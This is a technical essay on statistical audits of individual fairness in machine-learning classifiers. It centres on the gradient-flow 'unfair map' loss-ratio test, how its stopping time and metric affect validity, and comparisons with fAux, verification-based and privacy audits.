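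That share averaged 6% over 50 random splits of the data, and the lower end of its one-sided 95% confidence interval averaged 5%. By these averages the model failed, because Xue and colleagues had set the threshold at 3.65%, the midpoint of several estimates of the proportion of US prisoners who are innocent. Reweighting the training data to reduce differences between groups raised the statistic to 15%, because the new model gave race a large coefficient.

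The method becomes impractical when there are many possible records. Ten features with ten values each allow ten billion records, and the linear program has a variable for every ordered pair of them. If a feature is continuous, an auditor cannot list every possible record.

### The gradient flow and the unfair map

Maity and colleagues, who include all three authors of the finite-space test, handle continuous features by testing what a stopped search finds. For a record x₀ with label y₀, their search follows the differential equation

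$$\dot X(t)=\nabla_x\big\{\ell(f(X(t)),y_0)-\lambda\,d_x^2(X(t),x_0)\big\},\qquad X(0)=x_0$$

The expression in braces is the penalised objective described earlier. At every moment, the point moves in the direction that raises this objective fastest, at a speed equal to the length of the gradient. The search always starts at the original record. At a stopping time T, fixed in advance, the auditor cuts it off and takes the point it has reached:

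$$\Phi(x_0,y_0)=X(T)$$

Maity and colleagues call Φ the unfair map, because it sends each record to a comparable one on which the model does worse.

The penalty limits movement in some directions, but in others only T does. Suppose the loss has a constant slope a along a sensitive direction and a constant slope b along a direction that the fair metric counts. After time T, the point has moved

$$aT\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{b}{2\lambda}\big(1-e^{-2\lambda T}\big)$$

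With λ = 50, T = 5 and both slopes equal to 1, the search moves 5 units along the sensitive direction and only 0.01 along the other.

If a logistic regression gives any weight to a sensitive direction, its loss rises without limit along that direction, and moving along it adds no distance under the metric. The penalised objective therefore has no maximum unless the auditor bounds the features, but the stopped search still returns a definite point.

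For Φ to be well defined, the equation must have exactly one solution up to time T. Write g(x) for the gradient on its right-hand side. Maity and colleagues assume that g is Lipschitz, which means that for some constant L

$$\lVert g(x_1)-g(x_2)\rVert_2\le L\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert_2$$

Without the Lipschitz condition, X(T) may not be unique or may not exist. If a point starts at 0 and its speed is 2√x, it can stay at 0 forever or follow the path x = t², so X(T) is not unique. If it starts at 1 and its speed is x², its path is 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1, so X(2) does not exist. The Lipschitz condition rules out both problems because it limits how sharply the speed can change with position.

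ReLU networks do not generally satisfy this condition because of their kinks. The test can still work for them because the auditor's program takes a fixed number of discrete steps. If the program has a fixed rule for choosing a gradient at a kink, it returns one point for each record even if the differential equation has no unique solution.

### Euler steps and their error

The simplest way to follow the flow is the forward Euler method, which holds the gradient fixed for a short time η, takes a step, and computes the gradient again:

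$$x^{(k)}=x^{(k-1)}+\eta_k\,g(x^{(k-1)})$$

This is gradient ascent without PGD's sign function, projection or random start. The stopping time T is the sum of the step sizes η₁, η₂ and so on, so it depends on how large the steps are as well as how many there are. The 500 steps of 0.01 on the Adult data give T = 5, whereas the 400 shrinking steps that Maity and colleagues used on simulated data give about 0.39.

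They prove that the Euler points stay close to the exact path if the steps are small enough:

$$\max_k\lVert X(t_k)-x^{(k)}\rVert_2\;\le\;\frac{h\,m\sqrt d}{2L}\big(e^{LT}-1\big)$$

Here tₖ is the time after k steps, h is the largest step size, d is the number of features, and m bounds how quickly any coordinate's speed can change along the path. The error has two sources. A step of length η follows a straight line while the true path may curve, which adds an error of at most m√d·η²/2. Any existing error changes the next gradient, which can multiply that error by up to 1 + Lη. This multiplier is at most e^(Lη), so errors can grow by a factor of at most e^(LT) over the whole search.

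Halving the step size h halves the bound, but the bound grows exponentially with the search time T. With L = 1, m = 1, d = 25 and h = 0.01, the bound is 0.043 at T = 1 and 3.7 at T = 5.

At the settings used for the Adult data, the bound is far too large to be useful. With λ = 50, the penalty alone has a curvature of 100 in the directions that the metric counts, so L is at least about 100 unless the curvature of the loss offsets it. LT is then about 500, and e^500 is roughly 10²¹⁷. The actual error is probably much smaller, because the penalty pulls nearby paths together, while the bound treats its curvature as if it pushed them apart. Step size still matters because, where the loss is roughly linear in these directions, steps longer than 0.02 would overshoot by more each time.

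The test can still be valid when the Euler path is inaccurate, because an auditor who fixes the Euler procedure beforehand can define Φ as the point it returns and calibrate the test for that point. The error bound matters when interpreting the result as a property of the continuous flow, or when comparing audits that used different step sizes.

### The loss ratio

For each record, the auditor divides the loss at the point the search returns by the original loss:

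$$r_i=\frac{\ell_i(T)}{\ell_i(0)}$$

where ℓᵢ(t) is the model's loss at the point that the search from record i has reached at time t.

This ratio is never below 1 along the exact flow. The penalised objective rises at a rate of ‖g‖², which cannot be negative, and the penalty starts at zero, so the loss must rise by at least as much as the penalty. Euler steps that overshoot can push the ratio below 1.

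The null hypothesis is that the average ratio in the population, τ, is at most some tolerance δ > 1. Maity and colleagues call τ the audit value. The auditor estimates it by the sample mean, with the sample standard deviation as a measure of spread:

$$S_n=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i,\qquad V_n=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^n(r_i-S_n)^2}$$

The test rejects the null hypothesis if

$$S_n-\frac{z\,V_n}{\sqrt n}>\delta$$

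where z is 1.645 for a Type I error rate of 5%. The left-hand side is a lower confidence bound for τ, so the auditor rejects only when the whole one-sided confidence interval lies above the tolerance.

An advantage of a ratio is that δ limits the proportional rise in loss, so its meaning does not depend on the scale of the loss. The test's result still can, because multiplying the loss by a constant changes where the search ends unless the auditor also adjusts λ and T. A ratio can also exaggerate small changes on records that the model already classifies confidently. If the probability of the correct class falls from 0.999 to 0.99, cross-entropy rises tenfold, although the prediction hardly changes. A fall from 0.6 to 0.4 gives a ratio of only 1.8, even though it makes a two-class prediction wrong. Maity and colleagues acknowledge that small original losses inflate the variance and reduce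 the test's power.

### The four-fifths threshold

They set δ = 1.25, the reciprocal of 4/5, by analogy with a rule for job selection in the United States. The rule comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) adopted with three other government bodies. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. For example, an employer who hires 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another has a ratio of 0.75, which is below the threshold of 0.8.

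The analogy is loose because a rise in loss is not a difference in selection rates. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, multiplying cross-entropy by 1.25 lowers that probability only to 0.877. The test also applies the limit to an average, so a model could have a ratio of 1.5 on half the records and 1 on the other half and still be within the tolerance. The original rule is also only a guide. Under the EEOC text, smaller differences may count as adverse impact, and larger ones may not if they come from small numbers and are not statistically significant.

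The rule's legal future is uncertain. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel described the guidelines as still in effect but concluded that they are unconstitutional. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The test does not depend on the rule mathematically, since its calibration works for any δ fixed in advance.

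### Why the central limit theorem applies

The central limit theorem says that the average of many independent draws from one distribution is approximately normal if their variance is finite. The ratios meet its conditions when the records are independent draws from the population and the auditor has fixed the model and the search beforehand. Φ then acts on each record separately, so rᵢ depends only on record i. Maity and colleagues conclude that

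$$\frac{\sqrt n\,(S_n-\tau)}{V_n}\;\longrightarrow\;\mathcal N(0,1)$$

as the number of records grows. The central limit theorem gives this result with the true standard deviation in place of Vₙ, and the two become indistinguishable in large samples. Nothing in the argument requires Φ to find a maximum. Gao and colleagues' convergence theorem similarly limits its conclusion to the loss at the points an attack returns.

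If N is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the chance of rejection is approximately

$$N\!\left(\frac{\sqrt n\,(\tau-\delta)}{V_n}-z\right)$$

When τ equals δ, the chance of rejection is N(−1.645), or 5%. As n grows, this chance approaches zero if τ is below δ and one if τ is above δ.

Independence would fail if the attack on one record depended on the others. Several designs would cause this:

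- A shared budget couples the records, because moving one of them further leaves less for the rest. Maity and colleagues avoid this by fixing λ instead of choosing it to meet a total budget.
- A single perturbation fitted to a whole batch and added to every record makes each ratio depend on the entire batch.
- A search that starts from the previous record's result, or sets its step size from a running average over earlier batches as *SORA* does, carries information from one record to the next.
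- Batch normalisation in training mode makes the model's output on one record depend on the others in the batch. Networks normally use stored averages after training, which avoids the problem.
- An auditor who tries several stopping times on the same data and reports the most damaging one has let the data choose Φ.

Separate random starts would not cause this problem, because each ratio would still depend only on its own record and its own random draw.

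Even weak coupling can invalidate the test. Suppose it gives every pair of ratios a correlation of 0.05. With 100 records, the standard error of the average ratio is about 2.4 times what it would be without the correlation, but the formula Vₙ/√n does not reflect the increase. A test with a nominal Type I error rate of 5% would reject about a quarter of the time when τ equals δ. If records affect one another only within batches, and there are many batches of the same size, the auditor can repair the test by treating each batch's average as one observation.

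In the Adult experiment, Maity and colleagues learned the fair metric from the same test data they audited, so each record slightly influenced how the search treated the others. Their theorem, however, assumes a fixed metric. The effect may be small with about 9,000 records, but learning the metric from separate data would remove it.

Doherty, Wicker and colleagues (2023), in *Individual Fairness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, use the same independence in a different audit. Their networks average predictions over many plausible settings of the weights. For each sampled person, a version of FGSM or PGD adapted to the fair metric searches for a similar person with a different prediction, and the auditor records whether the difference exceeds a tolerance. Since each outcome is either yes or no, a Chernoff bound gives the required sample size without a normal approximation:

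$$n>\frac{1}{2\theta^2}\ln\frac{2}{\gamma}$$

In a sample of 738 people, the share who pass is within θ = 0.05 of the true share with probability at least 1 − γ = 0.95. This guarantee covers only differences that the attack finds.

### Testing error rates instead of losses

An auditor may care more about wrong decisions than about loss. A ratio of errors for each person is undefined whenever the original prediction is correct, because the denominator is zero. Maity and colleagues instead divide the overall error rate after the search (A) by the overall error rate before it (B). The search still uses a smooth loss.

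Since both rates vary from sample to sample, the confidence bound has to allow for both. If D is the share of records on which the model is right at one of the two points and wrong at the other, their formula simplifies to

$$\frac AB-\frac{z}{B^2}\sqrt{\frac{A\,B\,D}{n}}$$

Suppose the error rate among 1,000 people rises from 20% before the search to 26% after it, and the model still misclassifies everyone it misclassified before. Then D is 6%, the ratio is 1.30 and the lower bound is 1.227. With δ = 1.25, the test does not reject.

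### A worked example and the cost in power

Suppose an auditor has 100 records, the loss ratios have a standard deviation of 0.60, and the Type I error rate is 5%. The auditor subtracts 1.645 × 0.60/√100 ≈ 0.099 from the average ratio. The table compares two searches on the same model and records and, for simplicity, uses the same standard deviation for both.

| Search | Average ratio Sₙ | Lower bound | Decision at δ = 1.25 |
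|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 1.40 | 1.301 | Reject |
| Shorter | 1.30 | 1.201 | Do not reject |

The two decisions are consistent because changing T changes Φ and therefore the null hypothesis. Only the longer search provides evidence that its own audit value exceeds 1.25.

Maity and colleagues claim that defining the statistic this way makes it easier to compute and to reproduce. Numerical methods for following a differential equation from a known starting point are well developed, whereas finding the maximum of a non-convex function is hard. The result of a search for the maximum depends heavily on the algorithm and the starting point, and their definition specifies both. To reproduce an audit exactly, another auditor would also need λ, T, the step sizes and the fair metric.

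They note that stopping the search early reduces the test's power, because the test can detect only the unfairness that the search finds. The formula for the chance of rejection shows how large this loss can be. If the true audit values are 1.40 for the longer search and 1.30 for the shorter one, 100 records give the longer search about an 80% chance of rejection and the shorter one about 21%. The shorter search would need about 890 records to reach 80%. If an even shorter search had an audit value of 1.25 or less, the chance of rejection would stay at or below about 5% however many records the auditor collected.

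## What the fairness test does and does not establish

If the test rejects a model, the auditor can usually conclude that the model treats some comparable people too differently. A pass supports a much weaker conclusion. The test can be relevant to two null hypotheses, but its error guarantee covers only one.

### Two null hypotheses

Let C(x) be the set of people whom the auditor counts as comparable to x, for example everyone within a chosen fair distance whose features are plausible. Write ℓ(x) for the model's loss at x, given the label y. The stopped-point hypothesis and the worst-case hypothesis are

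$$\tau_T=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\ell(\Phi(x,y))}{\ell(x)}\right]\le\delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tau^{*}=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\max_{x'\in C(x)}\frac{\ell(x')}{\ell(x)}\right]\le\delta$$

In large samples, the test limits the chance of wrongly rejecting the stopped-point hypothesis, for any T that the auditor fixes in advance.

A rejection also counts against the worst-case hypothesis if every stopped point lies in C(x). No record's ratio at its stopped point can then exceed its largest ratio over C(x), so τ_T ≤ τ*. If the worst-case hypothesis is true, τ_T is also at most δ, and the test rejects at most about 5% of the time.

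The argument does not work in reverse, because τ_T could be 1.1 while τ* is 3. Accuracy under attack has the same limitation, since it is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

A pass is weak evidence even about the stopped points. In the earlier example with 100 records, the shorter search let the model pass with an average ratio of 1.30, which is above the tolerance of 1.25. To show that τ_T is within the tolerance, the auditor needs an upper confidence bound below 1.25, which in that example means an average below about 1.15. The guarantee does not support Maity and colleagues' claim that error control lets auditors "certify whether an ML model will behave fairly at test time".

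The auditor must also check that the stopped points are in C(x), because the penalty discourages distance but sets no limit on it. Along the exact flow, the loss rises by at least as much as the penalty, so when λ = 50, a record whose loss rises by 2 has moved a fair distance of at most 0.2. It may still have moved a long way along the sensitive directions. Castiglione, Wu and colleagues (2022) warn in *fAux* that searches of this kind can produce inputs unlike any in the data.

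A simple fix is to define C(x) beforehand and assign a ratio of 1 to any record whose stopped point falls outside it. This is equivalent to using the original record in place of the stopped point, and the original is always comparable to itself. The fix may reduce power, but a rejection is still evidence against both hypotheses.

### Results on the Adult data

Maity and colleagues audited four income classifiers, none of which had race or gender as an input. They repeated the experiment on ten random splits of the data. They give the number of steps as T = 500, which corresponds to a flow time of 5.

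The baseline was an ordinary neural network. "Projection" removed the sensitive directions from the data before training. "Reductions" trained a model constrained to have similar error rates across groups. SenSR, the method of Yurochkin and colleagues, trained a model against a worst-case search much like the auditor's.

| Classifier | Balanced accuracy | Gender gap | Loss-ratio statistic | Share rejected | Error-rate statistic | Share rejected |
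|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 81.7% | −0.151 | 3.676 ± 2.164 | 1.0 | 2.262 | 1.0 |
| Projection | 82.5% | −0.147 | 1.660 ± 0.355 | 0.9 | 1.800 | 0.8 |
| Reductions | 80.0% | 0.001 | 5.712 ± 2.264 | 1.0 | 3.275 | 1.0 |
| SenSR | 76.5% | −0.074 | 1.021 ± 0.008 | 0.0 | 1.081 | 0.0 |

Both statistics are lower confidence bounds, and the test rejects when they exceed 1.25. The ± figures are standard deviations across the ten splits. The gender gap is the average of the differences between men and women in true-positive and false-positive rates.

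Reductions almost eliminated the gender gap but had the highest loss-ratio statistic. Maity and colleagues conjecture that methods for group fairness may force outcomes to balance by treating similar people in different groups differently. The evidence that these methods make individual fairness worse is limited, because the spread across splits is large and the order was reversed on the COMPAS data, where the statistic was 2.385 for the baseline and 1.763 for reductions. The test rejected both COMPAS models every time.

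A standard deviation above 2 is surprisingly large for audits of about 9,000 records each. The networks differed between splits, but a few records with tiny original losses may also have dominated the averages, in which case the normal approximation could be poor. An auditor can guard against this by capping each ratio at a value chosen beforehand, such as 10. Capping can only lower the average, so a rejection means as much as it would without the cap.

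The projection result is surprising because this model cannot respond to movement along the directions it removed. Maity and colleagues learned those directions from the training data, but they learned the audit's fair metric from the test data. The two sets of directions probably differed slightly, leaving the model with a small slope in a direction where the fair metric counted movement as zero distance.

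Whether the test detects a small slope depends on T. Maity and colleagues found that the test rejected the unfair classifiers only when T was large enough, while SenSR passed at every T they tried. They recommend running the flow for as long as the computation budget allows, to reduce the chance of missing an unfair model.

### What a longer search does to a logistic model

This advice makes sense if extra time brings the search closer to a fixed maximum. But a logistic regression on an unbounded feature space may have no maximum.

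Take a model with two features and a label y of 1 or −1, and let the fair metric ignore x₁. Its squared distance is then (x₂ − x₂′)². Write the score of the wrong label as

$$s=-y\,(b+\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2)$$

The loss is ln(1 + eˢ), and its slope in s is q = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. Since x₁ moves without penalty, its movement raises s at a rate of θ₁²q. The penalty holds x₂ back, so movement in x₂ adds some amount w between 0 and θ₂²/(2λ). Therefore

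$$s(T)=s(0)+\theta_1^2\int_0^T q\,dt+w(T)$$

The score s never falls below its starting value, so neither does q, and the integral grows without limit whenever θ₁ is not zero. As s grows, q approaches 1 and the loss approaches s. For large T, the loss therefore grows like θ₁²T.

If θ₂ = 0, the equation has an exact solution:

$$s(T)-e^{-s(T)}=s(0)-e^{-s(0)}+\theta_1^2T$$

If the model gives a record a 50% chance of either label, then s(0) = 0. The record's loss reaches 1.25 times its original value when θ₁²T ≈ 0.595, so the loss exceeds the tolerance only if |θ₁| is greater than about √(0.595/T).

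| Flow time T | Smallest weight θ₁ that takes the ratio to 1.25 |
|---|---|
| 0.39 | 1.24 |
| 5 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 0.035 |

In Maity and colleagues' simulation, the flow time was about 0.39 and the test allowed values of θ₁ up to about 1.5. That limit is close to the 1.24 in the table. Records that the model classifies confidently need a larger weight or more time.

The same growth affects the whole test. For large T, each ratio is approximately θ₁²T/ℓᵢ(0), where ℓᵢ(0) is the record's original loss. Let A and B be the mean and standard deviation of 1/ℓᵢ(0) across the n audit records. The lower confidence bound is then approximately

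$$\theta_1^2\,T\left(A-\frac{zB}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

If the bracket is positive, the test rejects any nonzero θ₁ once T is large enough. With 9,000 records, the bracket is positive unless B is more than about 58 times A.

Maity and colleagues note that lowering δ towards 1 would make the test reject every model with a nonzero θ₁. Raising T with δ fixed at 1.25 has the same effect. T is therefore a second tolerance, and an auditor who treats it only as an approximation setting may reject models for trivial differences.

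For example, suppose θ₁ = 0.1. In the simulated data, the centres of the two groups are 3 units apart along x₁. Moving an undecided record by 3 units multiplies its loss by 1.23, which is within the tolerance. By T = 500, the search has moved it about 40 units and multiplied its loss by 5.8. The stopped-point hypothesis is false here, so rejecting it is not a Type I error, but the rejection concerns a point far from anyone in either group.

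The auditor can prevent this by limiting x₁ to a plausible range. The loss ratio then levels off as T grows, and for this logistic model a longer search approaches the true maximum. With a deep network, the search could still get stuck at a lower peak, but extending it would no longer produce ever more extreme people. An auditor who sets no limits should justify T as carefully as δ and report how the statistic changes with T.

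### When the fair metric is wrong

A longer search also makes errors in the fair metric more serious. When Maity and colleagues rotated the metric's free direction by 5° and 10° in their simulation, the test began to reject models with large values of θ₂, but it still classified models with θ₁ = 0 as fair.

The short flow time probably helped. After a rotation by β, the slope of the score along the free direction is θ₁cos β + θ₂sin β, which replaces θ₁ in the calculation above. With θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 4, the largest value in the simulation, the slope is 0.35 at 5° and 0.69 at 10°. Both are well below the threshold of 1.24 at T = 0.39. At T = 5 the threshold is 0.35, the same as the slope at 5°, so a model that is perfectly fair under the true metric could fail.

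Maity and colleagues bound the difference between a record's loss ratios under two metrics:

$$|r_1-r_2|\le\sqrt{\frac{\lambda\kappa}{L}}\;\frac{L_0De^{LT}}{c}$$

Here κ measures the error in the metric, and L limits how quickly the search's gradient can change. L₀ limits how quickly the loss can change, D is the width of the feature space, and c is the smallest possible loss. The bound assumes that the feature space is bounded and that the search stays inside it. Maity and colleagues call the second assumption mild because they always stop the search early. That is another reason to be cautious about very long searches.

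They conclude that the metric's error has a negligible effect on the test if κ shrinks faster than 1/n. Since κ typically falls as one over the square root of the number of records used to learn the metric, this requires far more than n² such records. This requirement is stricter than necessary, because the distance between the two search paths grows at a rate of at most L times itself plus λDκ, which gives a bound proportional to κ instead of √κ. The number of records would then only need to be much larger than n.

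If several metrics are plausible, the auditor can run the test under each and reject only if all the tests reject. This keeps the Type I error rate at 5% as long as one of the metrics is correct, though it reduces power.

Using a learned metric can give a badly wrong estimate of the largest fairness violation. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) compares fairness violations under learned and true metrics on twelve datasets. The largest violation differed by between 1% and 160%, with a median of about 15%. A second measure of violation differed by less than 1% on every dataset, so the size of the error depends on which measure the auditor uses.

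### Choosing T, kinks and step size

An auditor who chooses T after seeing the results loses the error guarantee. The same problem occurs in privacy audits, which attack a model to measure how much it reveals about its training data. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) found that many auditors choose the attack's decision threshold after seeing the results. In its re-analysis, uncorrected audits gave bounds above the theoretical limit up to four times as often as their confidence level allowed. Valid methods gave bounds 5% to 93% smaller.

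Most of their remedies would also work for choosing T. The table shows how much the fairness auditor would subtract from the average ratio with 100 records and a standard deviation of 0.60.

| Method | Amount subtracted |
|---|---|
| Fix T beforehand | 0.099 |
| Choose T on half the records and test on the other half | 0.140 |
| Try ten stopping times, each at a 0.5% error rate (Bonferroni correction) | 0.155 |
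| Choose T on each fifth of the records in turn, test on the rest at a 1% error rate and report the highest bound | 0.156 |

Fixing T beforehand requires the smallest correction, but a poor choice of T could reduce the test's power more than any of the corrections would. With thousands of records, setting some aside to choose T reduces power only slightly.

ReLU networks have kinks, which break the smoothness assumption, but the auditor can instead define the unfair map by the steps the program takes. Two programs may handle a kink differently, so another auditor needs the code to reproduce the result. The auditor can also search on a smoothed copy of the network and compute the losses on the original. The test remains valid because the copy only determines which points the auditor examines.

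The bound on the Euler error grows exponentially with T, so a longer search needs much smaller steps to keep the bound constant. With L = 1, extending T from 5 to 10 would take about 300 times as many steps. Maity and colleagues allow any globally stable method for solving differential equations, and some methods may need far fewer steps than Euler's. A practical way to check the step size is to halve it on separate records and see whether the average ratio changes.

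### The fAux comparison

Castiglione and colleagues compared the unfair map with their own test, fAux, which does not run a search. They train an auxiliary model to predict the protected attribute, such as gender, from the other features. For each record, they compare the auxiliary model's gradient with the audited model's. If the two gradients are large and point along the same line, changing the features that reveal gender would also change the audited model's prediction.

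Each of the eight datasets combines a pair of real ones with a controlled amount of bias, so each person's counterpart with a different protected attribute can be generated. Comparing the model's predictions for the two shows whether it treated that person unfairly. The table gives average precision, which measures how well a test ranks unfairly treated people above others. A perfect ranking scores 1.

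| Method | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient size under a linear fair metric | 0.402 | 0.709 |
| Unfair map | 0.400 | 0.820 |
| FlipTest, which generates a counterpart for each person | 0.433 | 0.880 |
| fAux, basic | 0.311 | 1.000 |
| fAux, normalised gradients | 0.815 | 1.000 |

With normalised gradients, fAux beat the unfair map on all eight datasets. But Castiglione and colleagues ran the unfair map with the penalty, step size and number of steps from its published code and did not tune them for the new data. Given how much T matters, this could have put the unfair map at a disadvantage.

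The fair metric may have mattered more than the search. The unfair map and the gradient-size test used the same linear metric, and the unfair map scored higher on five datasets and lower on three, so running a search gave no consistent advantage over a single gradient. fAux used a nonlinear auxiliary model, and Castiglione and colleagues attribute its advantage over the gradient-size tests to the more complex relationships this model can capture.

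The comparison also uses average precision, which measures how well a method identifies individuals, whereas Maity and colleagues test an average over the population. A method could rank individuals poorly and still control its Type I error rate.

fAux has limits of its own. It needs data on the protected attribute, became unreliable when the bias in the data was low, and examines only a small neighbourhood of each record. It can also flag features that a model may use legitimately, such as working hours when predicting income.

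### What recent audits do instead

Some recent methods try to use formal proof to check the worst case. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) describes Fairify, which translates a network into logical constraints. A solver then either proves that the network is individually fair or finds a person whom it treats unfairly. Such a proof would rule out every violation in the set it covers, including violations that can be hidden in an average ratio.

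Fairness is hard to prove in practice. In one set of results in *Correct-By-Construction* (2025), verification found violations in 19 cases, left 6 undecided and proved none fair. The paper builds certification into training, because verifying a finished model does not improve it. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) presents PyFair, which uses logical constraints to guide its tests along different paths through a network. The paper also states that finding no discrimination in such tests generally does not guarantee fairness.

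Other audits compare the prediction for each person with the predictions for the nearest people in the data, so they need neither gradients nor a search for new inputs. They compare real people, but they can miss unfairness towards plausible people who are not in the data.

The choice of neighbours can also be unstable. In *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits*, Binita Maity (2026) studied what happens when small errors move each record by up to ε. (Subha Maity, who led the work on the loss-ratio test, is a different researcher.) The distance between any two people changes by at most 2ε, so a person's neighbours stay the same if the nearest non-neighbour is more than 4ε further away than the furthest neighbour. If some neighbours change, the person's fairness score can change even though the model has not. In experiments on three datasets, neighbours changed most often on COMPAS.

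*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) tests group fairness using only a model's outputs. The audit queries one record at a time until it accepts the model, rejects it or returns an inconclusive result. On one model trained on the Adult dataset, with a large difference in positive predictions between men and women, the audit rejected the model after an average of 191 queries, compared with 4,000 for a fixed-size test. When the audit checked the same model's true-positive rates, 80% of runs were inconclusive, even though the model violated the tolerance.

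Explicitly reporting a result as inconclusive is more honest than counting every failure to reject the null hypothesis as a pass. But Pitsiorlas and colleagues do not claim exact error rates for their stopping rule.

### Learned two-sample tests and privacy audits

Two other kinds of test remain valid when their search is imperfect. A two-sample test asks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. Recent versions train a function h on part of the data to give higher values to one sample than to the other, then compare its averages on the rest. If the distributions P and Q are the same, then

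$$\mathbb{E}_P[h(X)]-\mathbb{E}_Q[h(X)]=0\quad\text{for every }h$$

Poor training therefore makes real differences harder to detect, but it cannot make a true null hypothesis false. According to *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (2026), learning determines power, while splitting the sample controls the Type I error rate. *Neural Wasserstein Two-Sample Tests* (2026) uses a ReLU network as h and calls this separation crucial to the test's validity. *Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* (2026) says the same approach works with kernels and classifiers because the learned statistic counts as fixed during calibration.

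A fairness auditor could use sample splitting to learn λ, T or a different search from one part of the data. However, running the flow for longer can raise a model's audit value above δ, whereas training h for longer can never create a difference between identical distributions. The increase is harmless to a claim about the worst case only if the search stays among comparable people.

Privacy audits are closer to the fairness test because they estimate a worst case from below. Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect a trained model. Its simplest form requires that adding the record multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where ε is a privacy parameter, not the size of a perturbation.

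The auditor trains many models with and without a chosen record and runs an attack that guesses whether each model saw it. Suppose the attack detects the record with probability t and raises a false alarm with probability a. Differential privacy requires t ≤ e^ε a, and *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) explains how auditors invert this relationship to get a lower bound:

$$\varepsilon\ge\ln\frac{t}{a}$$

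If t is 50% and a is 5%, then ε is at least 2.30. The auditor has to estimate both probabilities, so a valid audit uses a lower confidence limit for t and an upper one for a. With limits of 45% and 8%, the bound falls to 1.73.

A weak attack gives a valid but low bound on leakage. In *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks*, Michel, Basu and Kaufmann (2026) audited a series of updated releases of a classifier trained with differential privacy on images of clothing. As the number of released models grew, only their attack, which uses the change in the model when the target record enters training, still gave a positive lower bound. An auditor using one of the other attacks would have found no evidence of leakage.

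Privacy auditors also have a theoretical upper bound on ε, which holds if the developer has implemented the training algorithm correctly. They can compare it with the lower bound to see how much uncertainty remains. Fairness auditors usually have no upper bound on τ*, so a low statistic could mean either that the model is fair or that the search was weak.
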